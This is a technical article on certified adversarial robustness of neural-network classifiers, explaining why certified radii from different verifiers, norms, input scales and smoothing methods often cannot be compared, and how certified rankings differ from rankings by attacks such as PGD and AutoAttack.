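Delattre and colleagues argue that part of the gap in real networks arises because the standard certificate ignores the base classifier's smoothness. If the classifier's output probabilities change slowly near an input, the smoothed probability cannot fall as fast as in the worst case. They estimated local Lipschitz constants for two networks trained with noise at σ = 0.25 and got about 8 for LiResNet, which has Lipschitz limits built in, and 25 for an ordinary ResNet-110. At the same p_A, the standard certificate would therefore understate LiResNet's robustness by more. The difference shrinks when p_A is close to 1 or the noise is large.

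Including smoothness in the radius moved certified accuracy on LiResNet closer to attacked accuracy. The adjusted radius is an estimate, not a guarantee, because a search for the steepest nearby change can miss it. The attack was also fairly weak. The researchers acknowledge that it did not target the smoothed classifier directly and probably left attacked accuracy slightly too high, so part of the gap between the two curves is due to the attack.

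### Has robustness changed, or only its proof?

Certified accuracy rises either because the model has become more robust or because someone has found a better proof, and if the network hasn't changed, only the proof can have. Müller and colleagues give an example in which this difference reverses a ranking. They ran two verifiers, their own GPUPoly and the looser CR-IBP, on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Two of the networks had the same 18-layer architecture, but one was trained with PGD and the other with DiffAI, a certified training method.

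| Training | ℓ∞ size | Correct images | Certified by CR-IBP | Certified by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 |
| DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 |

The rows use different perturbation sizes, so they do not compare the training methods directly. But a proof at 8/255 also covers the smaller size of 1/500, so CR-IBP's results rank the DiffAI network higher at 1/500, by at least 138 images to none. That ranking is wrong, because GPUPoly proves that the PGD network is robust at 1/500 on 648 images, while the DiffAI network is correct on only 372 even without an attack. The sufficient condition therefore shows that the PGD network is more robust at this size, by at least 276 images.

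A size of 1/500 is only about half a brightness step, so the result has little practical importance, but it does show that a loose verifier can rank two real networks in the wrong order by a wide margin. At 8/255, it is unknown which network is more robust, because the table gives no proofs for the PGD network at that size and no attack results for either.

#### Three networks and three verifiers

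The same problem appeared in early work at a more realistic perturbation size. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested three networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1. Grad-NN was trained to minimise a bound on its gradient, LP-NN was trained with a bound from linear programming, and PGD-NN was trained adversarially without a bound. The paper's new verifier uses semidefinite programming (SDP), which is slower than linear programming but accounts for how neurons vary together.

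| Measure | Grad-NN | LP-NN | PGD-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by gradient bound | 65% | 7% | not applicable |
| Certified by linear programming | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Certified by SDP | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 85% | 82% | 91% |

Each of the two older verifiers gives much better results for the network trained on its own bound. Grad-NN is 58 points ahead of LP-NN under the gradient bound but 75 points behind under linear programming. The two networks are level under SDP.

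Raghunathan and colleagues explain that linear programming does so well on LP-NN because few of the network's ReLU units can switch between on and off within the permitted region. The bound is loose only at those units, which make up 20% of LP-NN's hidden units on a typical input, compared with 75% of Grad-NN's.

PGD-NN has the lowest certified accuracy under linear programming and the highest under SDP. Its SDP figure of 82% equals LP-NN's accuracy under attack, so apart from rounding, PGD-NN is at least as robust as LP-NN. Under linear programming, its certified accuracy was 78 points below LP-NN's. Part of that gap arose because Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bounds, which are quick to compute, for PGD-NN's inner layers when tighter bounds were possible.

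Inputs that no verifier can settle are probably less robust than certified ones. After the PGD attack, the true label's score exceeded the next highest by an average of 4.5 on images that SDP certified and 1.2 on images it did not. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks might succeed on many of the uncertified images. When the interval between a model's certified and attacked accuracy is wide, it is therefore unwise to assume that its true robust accuracy is near the top.

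#### Cascaded verification

A cascade of verifiers runs the fastest one first and the slower ones only on inputs not yet certified, so it certifies at least as many inputs as the best verifier in it. Maleki and colleagues applied a cascade of linear programming and SDP to Grad-NN and LP-NN at four perturbation sizes. The last two columns give the interval from the cascade's certified accuracy to the accuracy under a PGD attack.

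| ℓ∞ size | Grad-NN, linear programming | LP-NN, linear programming | Grad-NN, robust accuracy | LP-NN, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 82% | 88–90% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 80% | 84% | 84–88% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 78% | 68–72% | 82–84% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 78% | 36–42% | 78% |

Linear programming alone gives LP-NN a large lead at every size. At 0.10, the entire 40-point lead comes from a difference in what the verifier could prove, and Grad-NN may even be slightly more robust. At 0.25, LP-NN's robust accuracy is 78% and Grad-NN's is at most 42%, so at least 36 points of the 64-point lead are a real difference in robustness. The linear programming results alone don't distinguish these two cases.

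The SDP results for the two networks are identical at every size, including running times to a hundredth of a minute, which suggests that one network's results were used for both. The conclusions at 0.20 and 0.25 still hold, because linear programming alone certifies LP-NN on 78% of the images, and the attack shows that Grad-NN is robust on at most 72% and 42%, respectively. The tie at 0.10 depends on SDP, but Raghunathan and colleagues also found a tie there. The 42% comes from the detailed results, while Maleki and colleagues give 48% in their opening example. All the percentages are even numbers, so the sample may have been only 50 images.

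#### Verification-friendly networks

Unlike a cascade, which leaves the network unchanged, *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) modifies the network after training to make it easier to verify. Layer by layer, it minimizes the total magnitude of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The new weights must keep the same labels on a validation set and leave each ReLU unit on or off as before for those inputs. With fewer active connections, a verifier's approximation errors have fewer paths along which to accumulate.

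For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 units, this raised the share of test images that a linear-bound verifier could certify against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.03 from 22.5% to 75.5%. With a second verifier, SafeDeep, the share rose from 41% to 79.5%. Here the increase could come from greater robustness, easier proofs or both.

Baninajjar and colleagues ran a complete verifier on both versions of the network. They checked each of 200 test images against all nine wrong labels, for a total of 1,800 checks with a limit of ten minutes each.

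| Original network | Modified: robust | Modified: not robust | Modified: unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Unfinished | 927 | 0 | 27 |

The number of cases proved robust rose from 41 to 1,237. In 269 of the new cases, the verifier had found a counterexample in the original network, so the modification made the network more robust there. In the other 927, the original check had run out of time, so the original network may already have been robust there.

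The modified network is still certainly more robust overall. Even if the original network passed all 954 of its unfinished checks, its total would be only 995, while the modified network provably passes 1,237, so the modification added at least 242 robust checks. It is unknown how much of the remaining increase is real. These figures count pairs of an image and a wrong label, whereas robust accuracy counts only images that pass all nine checks. They also cover only the smallest network. On the larger ones, more than 75% of the cases timed out.

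### When the guarantee is the goal

Someone who needs a guarantee can object that the gap is irrelevant because the certified radius is itself the goal. Robustness that nobody can prove is of no use in a safety case. Baninajjar and colleagues also modified networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, where a missed episode can be fatal. The number of verified samples rose by a factor of up to 24 for seizures and up to 34 for heartbeats. For a hospital that requires proofs, this is an improvement even if all those samples were already robust. After the changes, average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for heartbeats.

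The history of attacks supports this view. Raghunathan and colleagues recall that attackers broke one defence within five days of publication, and that one paper's attacks broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. Accuracy under attack can drop whenever someone invents a better attack, while a sound certificate covers attacks that do not exist yet. Zhai and colleagues give this as a reason to train on the certified radius directly. But they describe robustness itself as the ultimate goal, and use the certified radius as a proxy because the robust radius is too hard to compute.

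The objection is right about the invented example. For a buyer who has to show proof, A is the better choice because it has guarantees for 55% of the inputs and B has them for only 40%, even though B's robust accuracy may be 68%. But the buyer can't take certified accuracies from just any verifier, because the comparison should use the strongest guarantee that anyone can obtain for each model in the time available. A buyer who relied on linear programming in 2018 would have rejected PGD-NN with a score of 0%, although SDP could give it the best guarantee of the three networks.

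Even the best guarantee leaves some inputs uncovered, and an attacker can choose those. Grad-NN and LP-NN both have a certified accuracy of 80% under SDP, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either. Their accuracies under attack, 85% and 82% respectively, are a reasonable but weak tie-breaker because a better attack could reverse the order.

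## What must match before certified radii are compared

Published certified radii are often not comparable, because researchers use different norms, input scales and ways of counting failures, and some of the radii are unsound. For smoothed models, the number of samples N used for certification should also match.

### Norms

Changing the norm can reverse a ranking even when every radius is exact. For example, suppose two linear classifiers, P and Q, both label the input (1, 0.6) correctly. P's score is the first value, and Q's is the sum of the two. The ℓ2 radius is the score divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and the ℓ∞ radius is the score divided by their ℓ1 norm. Q therefore has the larger ℓ2 radius (about 1.13 versus 1), but P has the larger ℓ∞ radius (1 versus 0.8).

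| Classifier | Weights | Score | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 1.13 | 0.8 |

Q is more robust in the ℓ2 norm and P is more robust in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both values by the full amount. Both changes help against Q, but P does not use the second value.

A certificate in one norm still gives some guarantee in another. If an attacker changes each of d input values by at most t, the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation is a sum of d terms, none larger than t², so the length is at most √d·t. In the other direction, no single change can be larger than the total length. Therefore

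‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For inputs of dimension d, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to R/√d, while an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to ε. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that an ℓp certificate of radius r covers ℓq perturbations up to r times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/q − 1/p).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. Covering an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, and covering 2/255 requires about 0.43. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, covering 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of their ImageNet sample at a radius of 3.0.

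Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 weakens the guarantee just as much. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 35.49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Those certificates prove robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.031, far below the radii of 0.25 and more at which researchers usually compare smoothed classifiers.

Converted radii are valid guarantees but poor evidence for a ranking. Dividing the ℓ2 radii of P and Q by √2 gives ℓ∞ guarantees of 0.71 and 0.8, which places Q ahead even though P's true ℓ∞ radius is larger. The conversion always keeps the ℓ2 order because it divides every radius by the same number. Finding the ℓ∞ order requires certifying or attacking the models directly in the ℓ∞ norm.

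#### A mismatch in intrusion detection

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses language models to classify descriptions of network connections as normal or as a type of attack. An attacker can set some features, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but not others, such as the number of bytes the server sends back. The method adds noise only to the features the attacker controls, and the certificate covers changes to those features alone.

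The smallest attack budget in the threat model lets the attacker change each controllable feature by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale, which is an ℓ∞ limit, while the certificates are in the ℓ2 norm. One of the datasets, CIC-IDS-2018, has 14 controllable features, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 covers changes of only 0.05/√14 ≈ 0.013 per feature. Covering the full budget takes a radius of √14 × 0.05 ≈ 0.187. The paper explains this mismatch and reports certified accuracy at both radii:

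| Dataset (controllable features) | Model | Required ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at 0.05 | At the required radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 (14) | LLaMA3 | 0.187 | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 (14) | Qwen3 | 0.187 | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 (25) | LLaMA3 | 0.250 | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 (25) | Qwen3 | 0.250 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 (27) | LLaMA3 | 0.260 | 75.6% | 65.5% |
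| RT-IoT2022 (27) | Qwen3 | 0.260 | 69.0% | 64.9% |

On RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 leads Qwen3 by 6.6 points at a radius of 0.05, but by only 0.6 points, or about one of the 168 test samples, at the radius that covers the threat. The threat model also includes budgets of 0.15 and 0.30 per feature, which require ℓ2 radii of at least 0.56 and 1.12. With σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies, no certified radius can exceed about 0.46, so none of the table's certificates covers either budget.

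The set of features that the attacker may change has to match too. On HIKARI-2021, a version of LLaMA3 trained and certified with noise on all 82 features had a certified accuracy of 99% at radius 0.05, compared with 82% for the version with noise on only the 25 controllable features. The first certificate covers all the perturbations that the second covers, plus others, so it is the better guarantee at that radius. On CIC-IDS-2018, the version with restricted noise had the higher certified accuracy, at 76% compared with 57%. The choice there depends on how certain it is that the attacker cannot affect the remaining features.

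### Input scale

A radius has the same units as the input. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for brightness values between 0 and 1 becomes 127.5 if the same values run from 0 to 255, as they do for some classifiers Jin and colleagues tested.

Preprocessing can change the scale less visibly. Many image pipelines subtract an average from each value and divide by a standard deviation before the network receives the image. Suppose a pipeline divides the first value by 0.2 and the second by 0.5. A radius of 1 in the processed input then allows the original first value to change by up to 0.2, or the second by up to 0.5, if only that value changes. The largest ℓ2 radius this certificate guarantees in the original input is 0.2, the smaller of the two. Comparing the radii of two models that use different preprocessing therefore requires converting them to the original units first.

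Image resolution also affects ℓ2 radii. If an image and a change to it are both enlarged by replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of copies, the ℓ2 length of the change doubles. A radius of 0.5 on the small image thus corresponds to 1.0 on the large one. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays the same.

When the features measure different things, a single radius can be hard to interpret. In the intrusion-detection data, some features are 0/1 flags that the attacker can set. Flipping one flag is a perturbation of size 1, which is larger than any radius the method can certify with σ = 0.25. The threat model limits each change to at most 0.30, which rules out such a flip, but a real attacker would face no such limit.

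Even in matching units, what a radius means in practice depends on how the data are spread out. Cullen and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 2 around an input might contain all the other samples in one dataset and none of them in another. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest images of different classes. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, is nearly half that distance for their sample of traffic signs but only about 4% of it for handwritten digits. These differences do not affect the order of two models tested on the same images, but one cannot tell from a radius of 0.03 on one dataset and 0.1 on another which model is better protected.

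### Errors and abstentions

Certified accuracy counts errors and abstentions as failures, and a score that leaves out abstentions can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A certifies 60 of 100 inputs correctly, misclassifies 10 and abstains on 30, while model B certifies 70 correctly and misclassifies 30. B leads 70% to 60% over all inputs, but A leads 86% to 70% if abstentions are left out.

This choice matters because abstention rates vary so much. In the intrusion-detection experiments with noise on the controllable features, they ranged from 0% to 78% at σ = 0.25. One of the paper's tables also puts percentages of different totals side by side. On CIC-IDS-2018, it gives a robustness under attack of 91.4%, which is a share of the samples the model classified correctly before the attack, and a certified accuracy of 67.5%, which is a share of all samples. Qwen3, the model with that certified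 accuracy, was correct on about 79% of the samples, so its robustness under attack would be roughly 72% of all samples. The different totals, which the paper acknowledges, therefore account for most of the apparent 24-point gap.

Treating abstentions separately from errors can be reasonable, for example if a person reviews every input on which the model abstains. The same rule must then apply to both models, and the number of abstentions should appear next to each score, since a model that always abstains never makes an error.

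An attack can also cause an abstention. Cullen and colleagues describe a type of Lipschitz certificate that guarantees only that two nearby inputs never receive different labels, so the model may still label one and abstain on the other. That may be enough for a spam filter with human review, but a car that needs an immediate answer requires a certificate that the label itself stays the same, because an attacker who forces an abstention has succeeded.

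### Radii that are too large

An unsound certificate can overstate robustness by any amount, so a weak model can rank first. The main causes of unsoundness are rounding errors, proofs that do not apply to the classifier, and software bugs.

#### Rounding

Suppose a linear classifier has a score of 2 and weights of length 3, so its exact radius is 2/3. A computer that keeps three decimal places stores this as 0.667. A perturbation of size 0.6668 is smaller than the stored radius but large enough to change the label. Real computers keep many more digits, but they also do many more calculations, and the rounding errors can accumulate.

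To find such cases in neural networks, Jin and colleagues moved each image in small steps until its label changed, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust at exactly that distance. It never was, but the verifier β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078 images on a very small network. The rate of about 15% mentioned earlier came from the same test on an ordinary network, with a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. A related search found violations for up to 21% of images with randomized smoothing, far above the allowed sampling risk of 0.1%.

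These rates are high because each test looked for an error at the edge of the certified region, so they do not show that the radii were far too large. In one example with a handwritten digit, the rounding error was in the thirteenth decimal place, too small to affect a ranking based on hundredths. But the error reached about 1,000 for a linear classifier that Jin and colleagues constructed with input values in the billions. Their proposed remedy, interval arithmetic, reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero.

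#### Noise that depends on the input

Applying a correct formula to a classifier that violates its assumptions can cause much larger errors. The radius formula for randomized smoothing, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), assumes that the noise level is the same at every input. Some researchers let the noise level vary, using little noise near a decision boundary and more elsewhere. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that such methods generally lacked a valid proof, so their certificates were not justified.

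The problem arises because nearly all Gaussian noise vectors in 3,072 dimensions have almost the same length, about 55.4σ, which is 27.7 for σ = 0.5 and 26.3 for σ = 0.475. Suppose a base classifier outputs label A for noisy copies more than 27 away from a particular image and label B for closer ones. With σ = 0.5, A gets about 98% of the votes at that image, and the formula gives a radius of about 1.0. If the noise level falls to 0.475 at a neighbouring image, A gets about 2% of the votes there, so the label changes however close the two images are.

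Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far the noise level can fall before certification becomes impossible. The table gives the lowest permitted ratio of the noise level at a nearby point to the noise level at the original input.

| Data | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

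For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, a 5% drop in the noise level anywhere within the desired radius rules out the certificate. For ImageNet, a drop of less than 1% is enough. Staying below these thresholds is necessary but not sufficient, because a useful radius requires even smaller changes. Súkeník and colleagues also derived a valid certificate for noise levels that change slowly enough. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids the problem by certifying the choice of noise level too.

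#### Discarded votes

A formula can also become invalid when a classifier discards some of its noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that takes a single number as input, labels negative numbers 0 and positive numbers 1, and discards any noisy copy from −1 to 1. With σ = 1 and an input of −0.1, about 18.4% of the copies fall below −1 and 13.6% above 1.

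Label 0 thus receives 57.6% of the votes that remain, and σΦ⁻¹(0.576) gives a radius of 0.19. But the vote is tied at an input of 0, only 0.1 away, and beyond that point the label changes. The proof of the radius formula tracks the share of all noisy copies that fall in a fixed region. When the input moves, the number of discarded copies changes too, so the share among the remaining votes can change faster than the proof allows. Using shares of all copies gives a valid radius:

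½( Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136) ) = ½( −0.9 + 1.1 ) = 0.1.

Khilji and colleagues then recertified a CIFAR-10 classifier released with AuditVotes, a smoothing method. AuditVotes keeps a noisy copy of an image only if the network gives some label a probability above 0.9, and it calculates the radius from the remaining votes. They also tested the classifier on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images. The table gives the results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

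| Test images | With discarding, original formula | With discarding, valid certificate | Without discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.07% | 32.02% | 39.17% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 44.14% | 17.52% | 23.95% |

On CIFAR-10, discarding uncertain votes appears to raise certified accuracy by 21 points, but with a valid certificate, discarding them lowers it by seven. Anyone who relied on the apparent gain to choose the version with the strongest proven guarantee would have picked the wrong one, although it is still unknown which version is harder to attack.

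Khilji and colleagues also searched for label changes inside the original radii of 128 images, which they had selected without looking at the model's output. They confirmed a change for 12 of them, which refutes those radii. The images were not a random sample, so the result does not show how common such errors are.

#### Errors in verifiers

A complete verifier can also produce a false proof if its software contains a bug. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, produced 94 faulty results. Ladner and colleagues also counted 58 from the eleventh-placed program and 955 from Agate, which finished last and which its developer describes as an early implementation. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and the second- and third-placed programs had none.

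The count includes both false proofs and cases in which a program reported a counterexample but failed to supply a valid one. The second kind of error would lower a model's certified accuracy instead of raising it. The count may also miss some false proofs. When programs disagreed, the organisers accepted a claim that a network was not robust only if it came with a valid counterexample, so a false proof could go unnoticed if no program found one.

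Two sets of test problems aim to expose bugs in verifiers. One consists of 100 logic problems with known answers, translated into neural networks. Three programs received penalties on it: Agate 42, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one. The other, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it and α,β-CROWN one.

Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted points that slightly violated the problem's limits, so a correct proof and an accepted counterexample could contradict each other. In 2026, the organisers ran the network themselves, and a point could refute another program's proof only if it met every condition with no tolerance. They hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Until then, running a second verifier and attacking the model inside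 its certified radii can reveal errors, but finding none does not prove the certificates are sound.

### What a certificate means for a deployed model

Researchers can exclude certificates around wrong predictions on a labelled test set, but users of a deployed model don't know which predictions are wrong. Cullen and colleagues therefore object to describing a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, and the input being certified may itself be misclassified or already attacked.

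In their example, a smoothed classifier gives every input the same label with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of about 0.34, although most of the labels may be wrong. An attack can also produce a wrong label with a certified radius. If an attacker moves an image by 0.8 into a region with the wrong label, the new image may have a certified radius of 0.3, and the user would see a certified prediction with no sign of the attack.

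Cullen and colleagues conclude that, with current certificates, users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. This holds when the user has no reliable limit on how far an attacker can move an image, but it goes too far when the user has one. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.25 and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.3. The original image must lie within that radius, so the classifier gives it the same label, and the attack cannot have changed the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, it was also wrong before the attack.

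They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because an attacker who can see the certified radius knows not to search inside it and can concentrate on larger perturbations. They are also concerned that the usual norms leave out many realistic changes. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change many pixels by large amounts, so a model with the larger ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radii may offer no better guarantee against rotation.

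Results on standard test sets may not carry over to other data. In the recertification by Khilji and colleagues, the certified accuracy of the classifier without discarding fell from 39.17% on CIFAR-10 to 23.95% on CIFAR-10.1, even though the two datasets are very similar. The two validly certified versions kept the same order, but a buyer who relied on the CIFAR-10 figure would have expected far more protection than could be certified on CIFAR-10.1.

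Cullen and colleagues consider the view that any certificate improves security, even if it leaves some attacks uncovered. They accept this but argue that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theatre". They do not measure how users respond, so the size of this effect is unknown. This possibility is a reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it does not weaken the case for choosing the model with the better valid certificate when everything else is equal.

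Cullen and colleagues argue that technical users need clear explanations too, and that these users' results eventually reach people without the same background. They are responding to the view that certification is still a research field whose technical users can be expected to understand its limits. The cases above support their first point. An ℓ2 radius of 0.05 looks as if it covers an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but does not, and AuditVotes, written by specialists in certification, reported radii that its formula could not justify.

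## How certified rankings compare with rankings from attacks

RobustBench, the largest public benchmark of robust image classifiers, ranks models by accuracy under attack and leaves out certified accuracy. Ranking the same models by certified accuracy can produce quite a different order, because an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, a sound certificate can only underestimate it, and the size of each error depends on the model.

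### How an attack ranks models

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss on the true label would change if each input value moved slightly. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, PGD starts at the original input, or at a random point near it, and repeats two operations:

1. Move every input value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
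2. If a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the limit.

The small ReLU network used earlier has a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and margin m = a₁ − a₂ + 1. Near the input (0.5, 0), the margin equals 2x₂ + 1, so its gradient is (0, 2) and PGD lowers x₂. With ε = 0.55 and a step of 0.2, x₂ moves to −0.2, then −0.4, then −0.6, which the projection changes to −0.55. At that point a₁ is 0 and the margin is −0.05, so the attack succeeds.

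Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), warn that a poor choice of step size or number of steps can make a model look more robust than it is. They therefore evaluate every model with AutoAttack, which needs no such choices. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss
- the same version of PGD with a loss that stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant
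- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's outputs but not its gradients

Each attack runs only on the inputs that earlier attacks failed to break, and an input counts towards attacked accuracy if it survives all four. The scale-free loss helps with overconfident networks. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves its decisions unchanged but pushes its probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero.

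RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models under perturbations of ℓ∞ size 8/255 or ℓ2 size 0.5, and ImageNet models under perturbations of ℓ∞ size 4/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page of collected benchmark results, ranks a 2023 model by Peng and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ size 8/255, with 71.1% accuracy under attack. CodeSOTA lists only three models for this test, so the top result on RobustBench may be higher.

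Models ranked next to each other often have almost the same accuracy under attack. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, contains an undated copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The models in places 30 and 31 have accuracies under attack of 59.66% and 59.64%, a difference of two images in 10,000. Adding one more attack to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the model in place 33 from 58.63% to 58.50%, a change more than six times as large as that difference.

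### Misleading gradients

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the gradient doesn't guide the search toward an error, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose the small network first rounds each input value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to the input then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at (0.5, 0). At ε = 0.6, PGD finds no error, although the input (0.5, −0.6) has a margin of −0.1. Rounding raises the true robust radius only from 0.5 to 0.55, but it keeps PGD from finding any errors.

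To limit the problem, Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from the leaderboard: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices when they classify, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. They argue that these features often stop standard attacks without making a model much more robust. Testing such models properly requires an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs for a particular defence, and nobody can standardise that work.

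AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets the rules. One warning sign is that Square Attack succeeds where the gradient-based attacks failed, because an attack with less information should not do better. Croce and colleagues saw this with one CIFAR-10 model, on which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

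The ban on random choices also excludes randomized smoothing, so readers cannot use the leaderboard to compare smoothed classifiers with its top-ranked models. The leaderboard does accept deterministic networks with certificates, and it lists at least one.

A weak attack overestimates the robustness of a fragile model, while a loose certified bound underestimates that of a robust one. Ranking by attacks therefore favours models whose adversarial examples are hard to find with gradients, and ranking by certificates favours models that are easy to bound.

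Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their list because certificates often understate robustness by a lot, especially for models without certified training, while attacks usually give more accurate estimates. This is reasonable for a list of the models that are hardest to attack, but a buyer can't learn from it which models have a guarantee.

### Adversarially trained teachers and certified students

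The clearest direct evidence comes from AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' method for training a certifiable "student" network with the help of an adversarially trained "teacher". Both networks have the same seven-layer architecture. One loss term trains the student to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, and a second tightens the student's interval bounds. The table compares the two networks in five settings, all with ℓ∞ perturbations.

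| Dataset and size | Network | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | 0 of 10 images |
| | Student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 of 10 images |
| | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
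| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | 0 of 10 images |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images |
| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The student has higher certified accuracy in all five settings, but the teacher has higher accuracy under AutoAttack in four of them. In the fifth, MNIST at 0.3, the student's certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack, so the student is certainly more robust, by at least 15 images in 10,000. In the other four, either model could have the higher true robust accuracy.

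The verifier was run on only ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of them, but its success rate on all images may not be zero. If it could certify 26% of a teacher's images within the limit, ten random images would all fail about 5% of the time. But every student has a certified accuracy above 26%, so the certified order is fairly secure.

The students' certified accuracies also limit how large AutoAttack's error can be. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is 0.85 points below its attacked accuracy, so the attacked accuracy is at most 0.85 points too high. At 2/255, it is at most 3.31 points too high. These limits support the view that AutoAttack works well on networks of this kind, but they do not apply to the teachers, which have no comparable lower bound on robust accuracy.

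The same reversal appears among leading models. SortNet, a network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, has the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at 40.39%. Its ordinary accuracy is 54.84%, so under any attack it would rank below the 34th model in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard, which has an attacked accuracy of 58.09%. The leader on CodeSOTA reaches 71.1% under attack, but that figure is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so it does not prove that the leader is more robust than SortNet.

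#### Three ways to train a student

Only the students were trained to be certifiable, so some disagreement between certified and attack-based rankings of teachers and students is expected. But the rankings also disagree about networks that all had certified training. Melis and colleagues trained students with three methods, using the same teacher, software and verifier. One of these, RSLAD-CERT, trains the student partly to match the teacher's output probabilities on clean images, while CC-DIST trains it to copy the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities.

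| Dataset and size | Method | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 79.87% | 68.27% | 64.36% |
| | CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 53.95% | 36.50% | 35.19% |
| | CC-DIST | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
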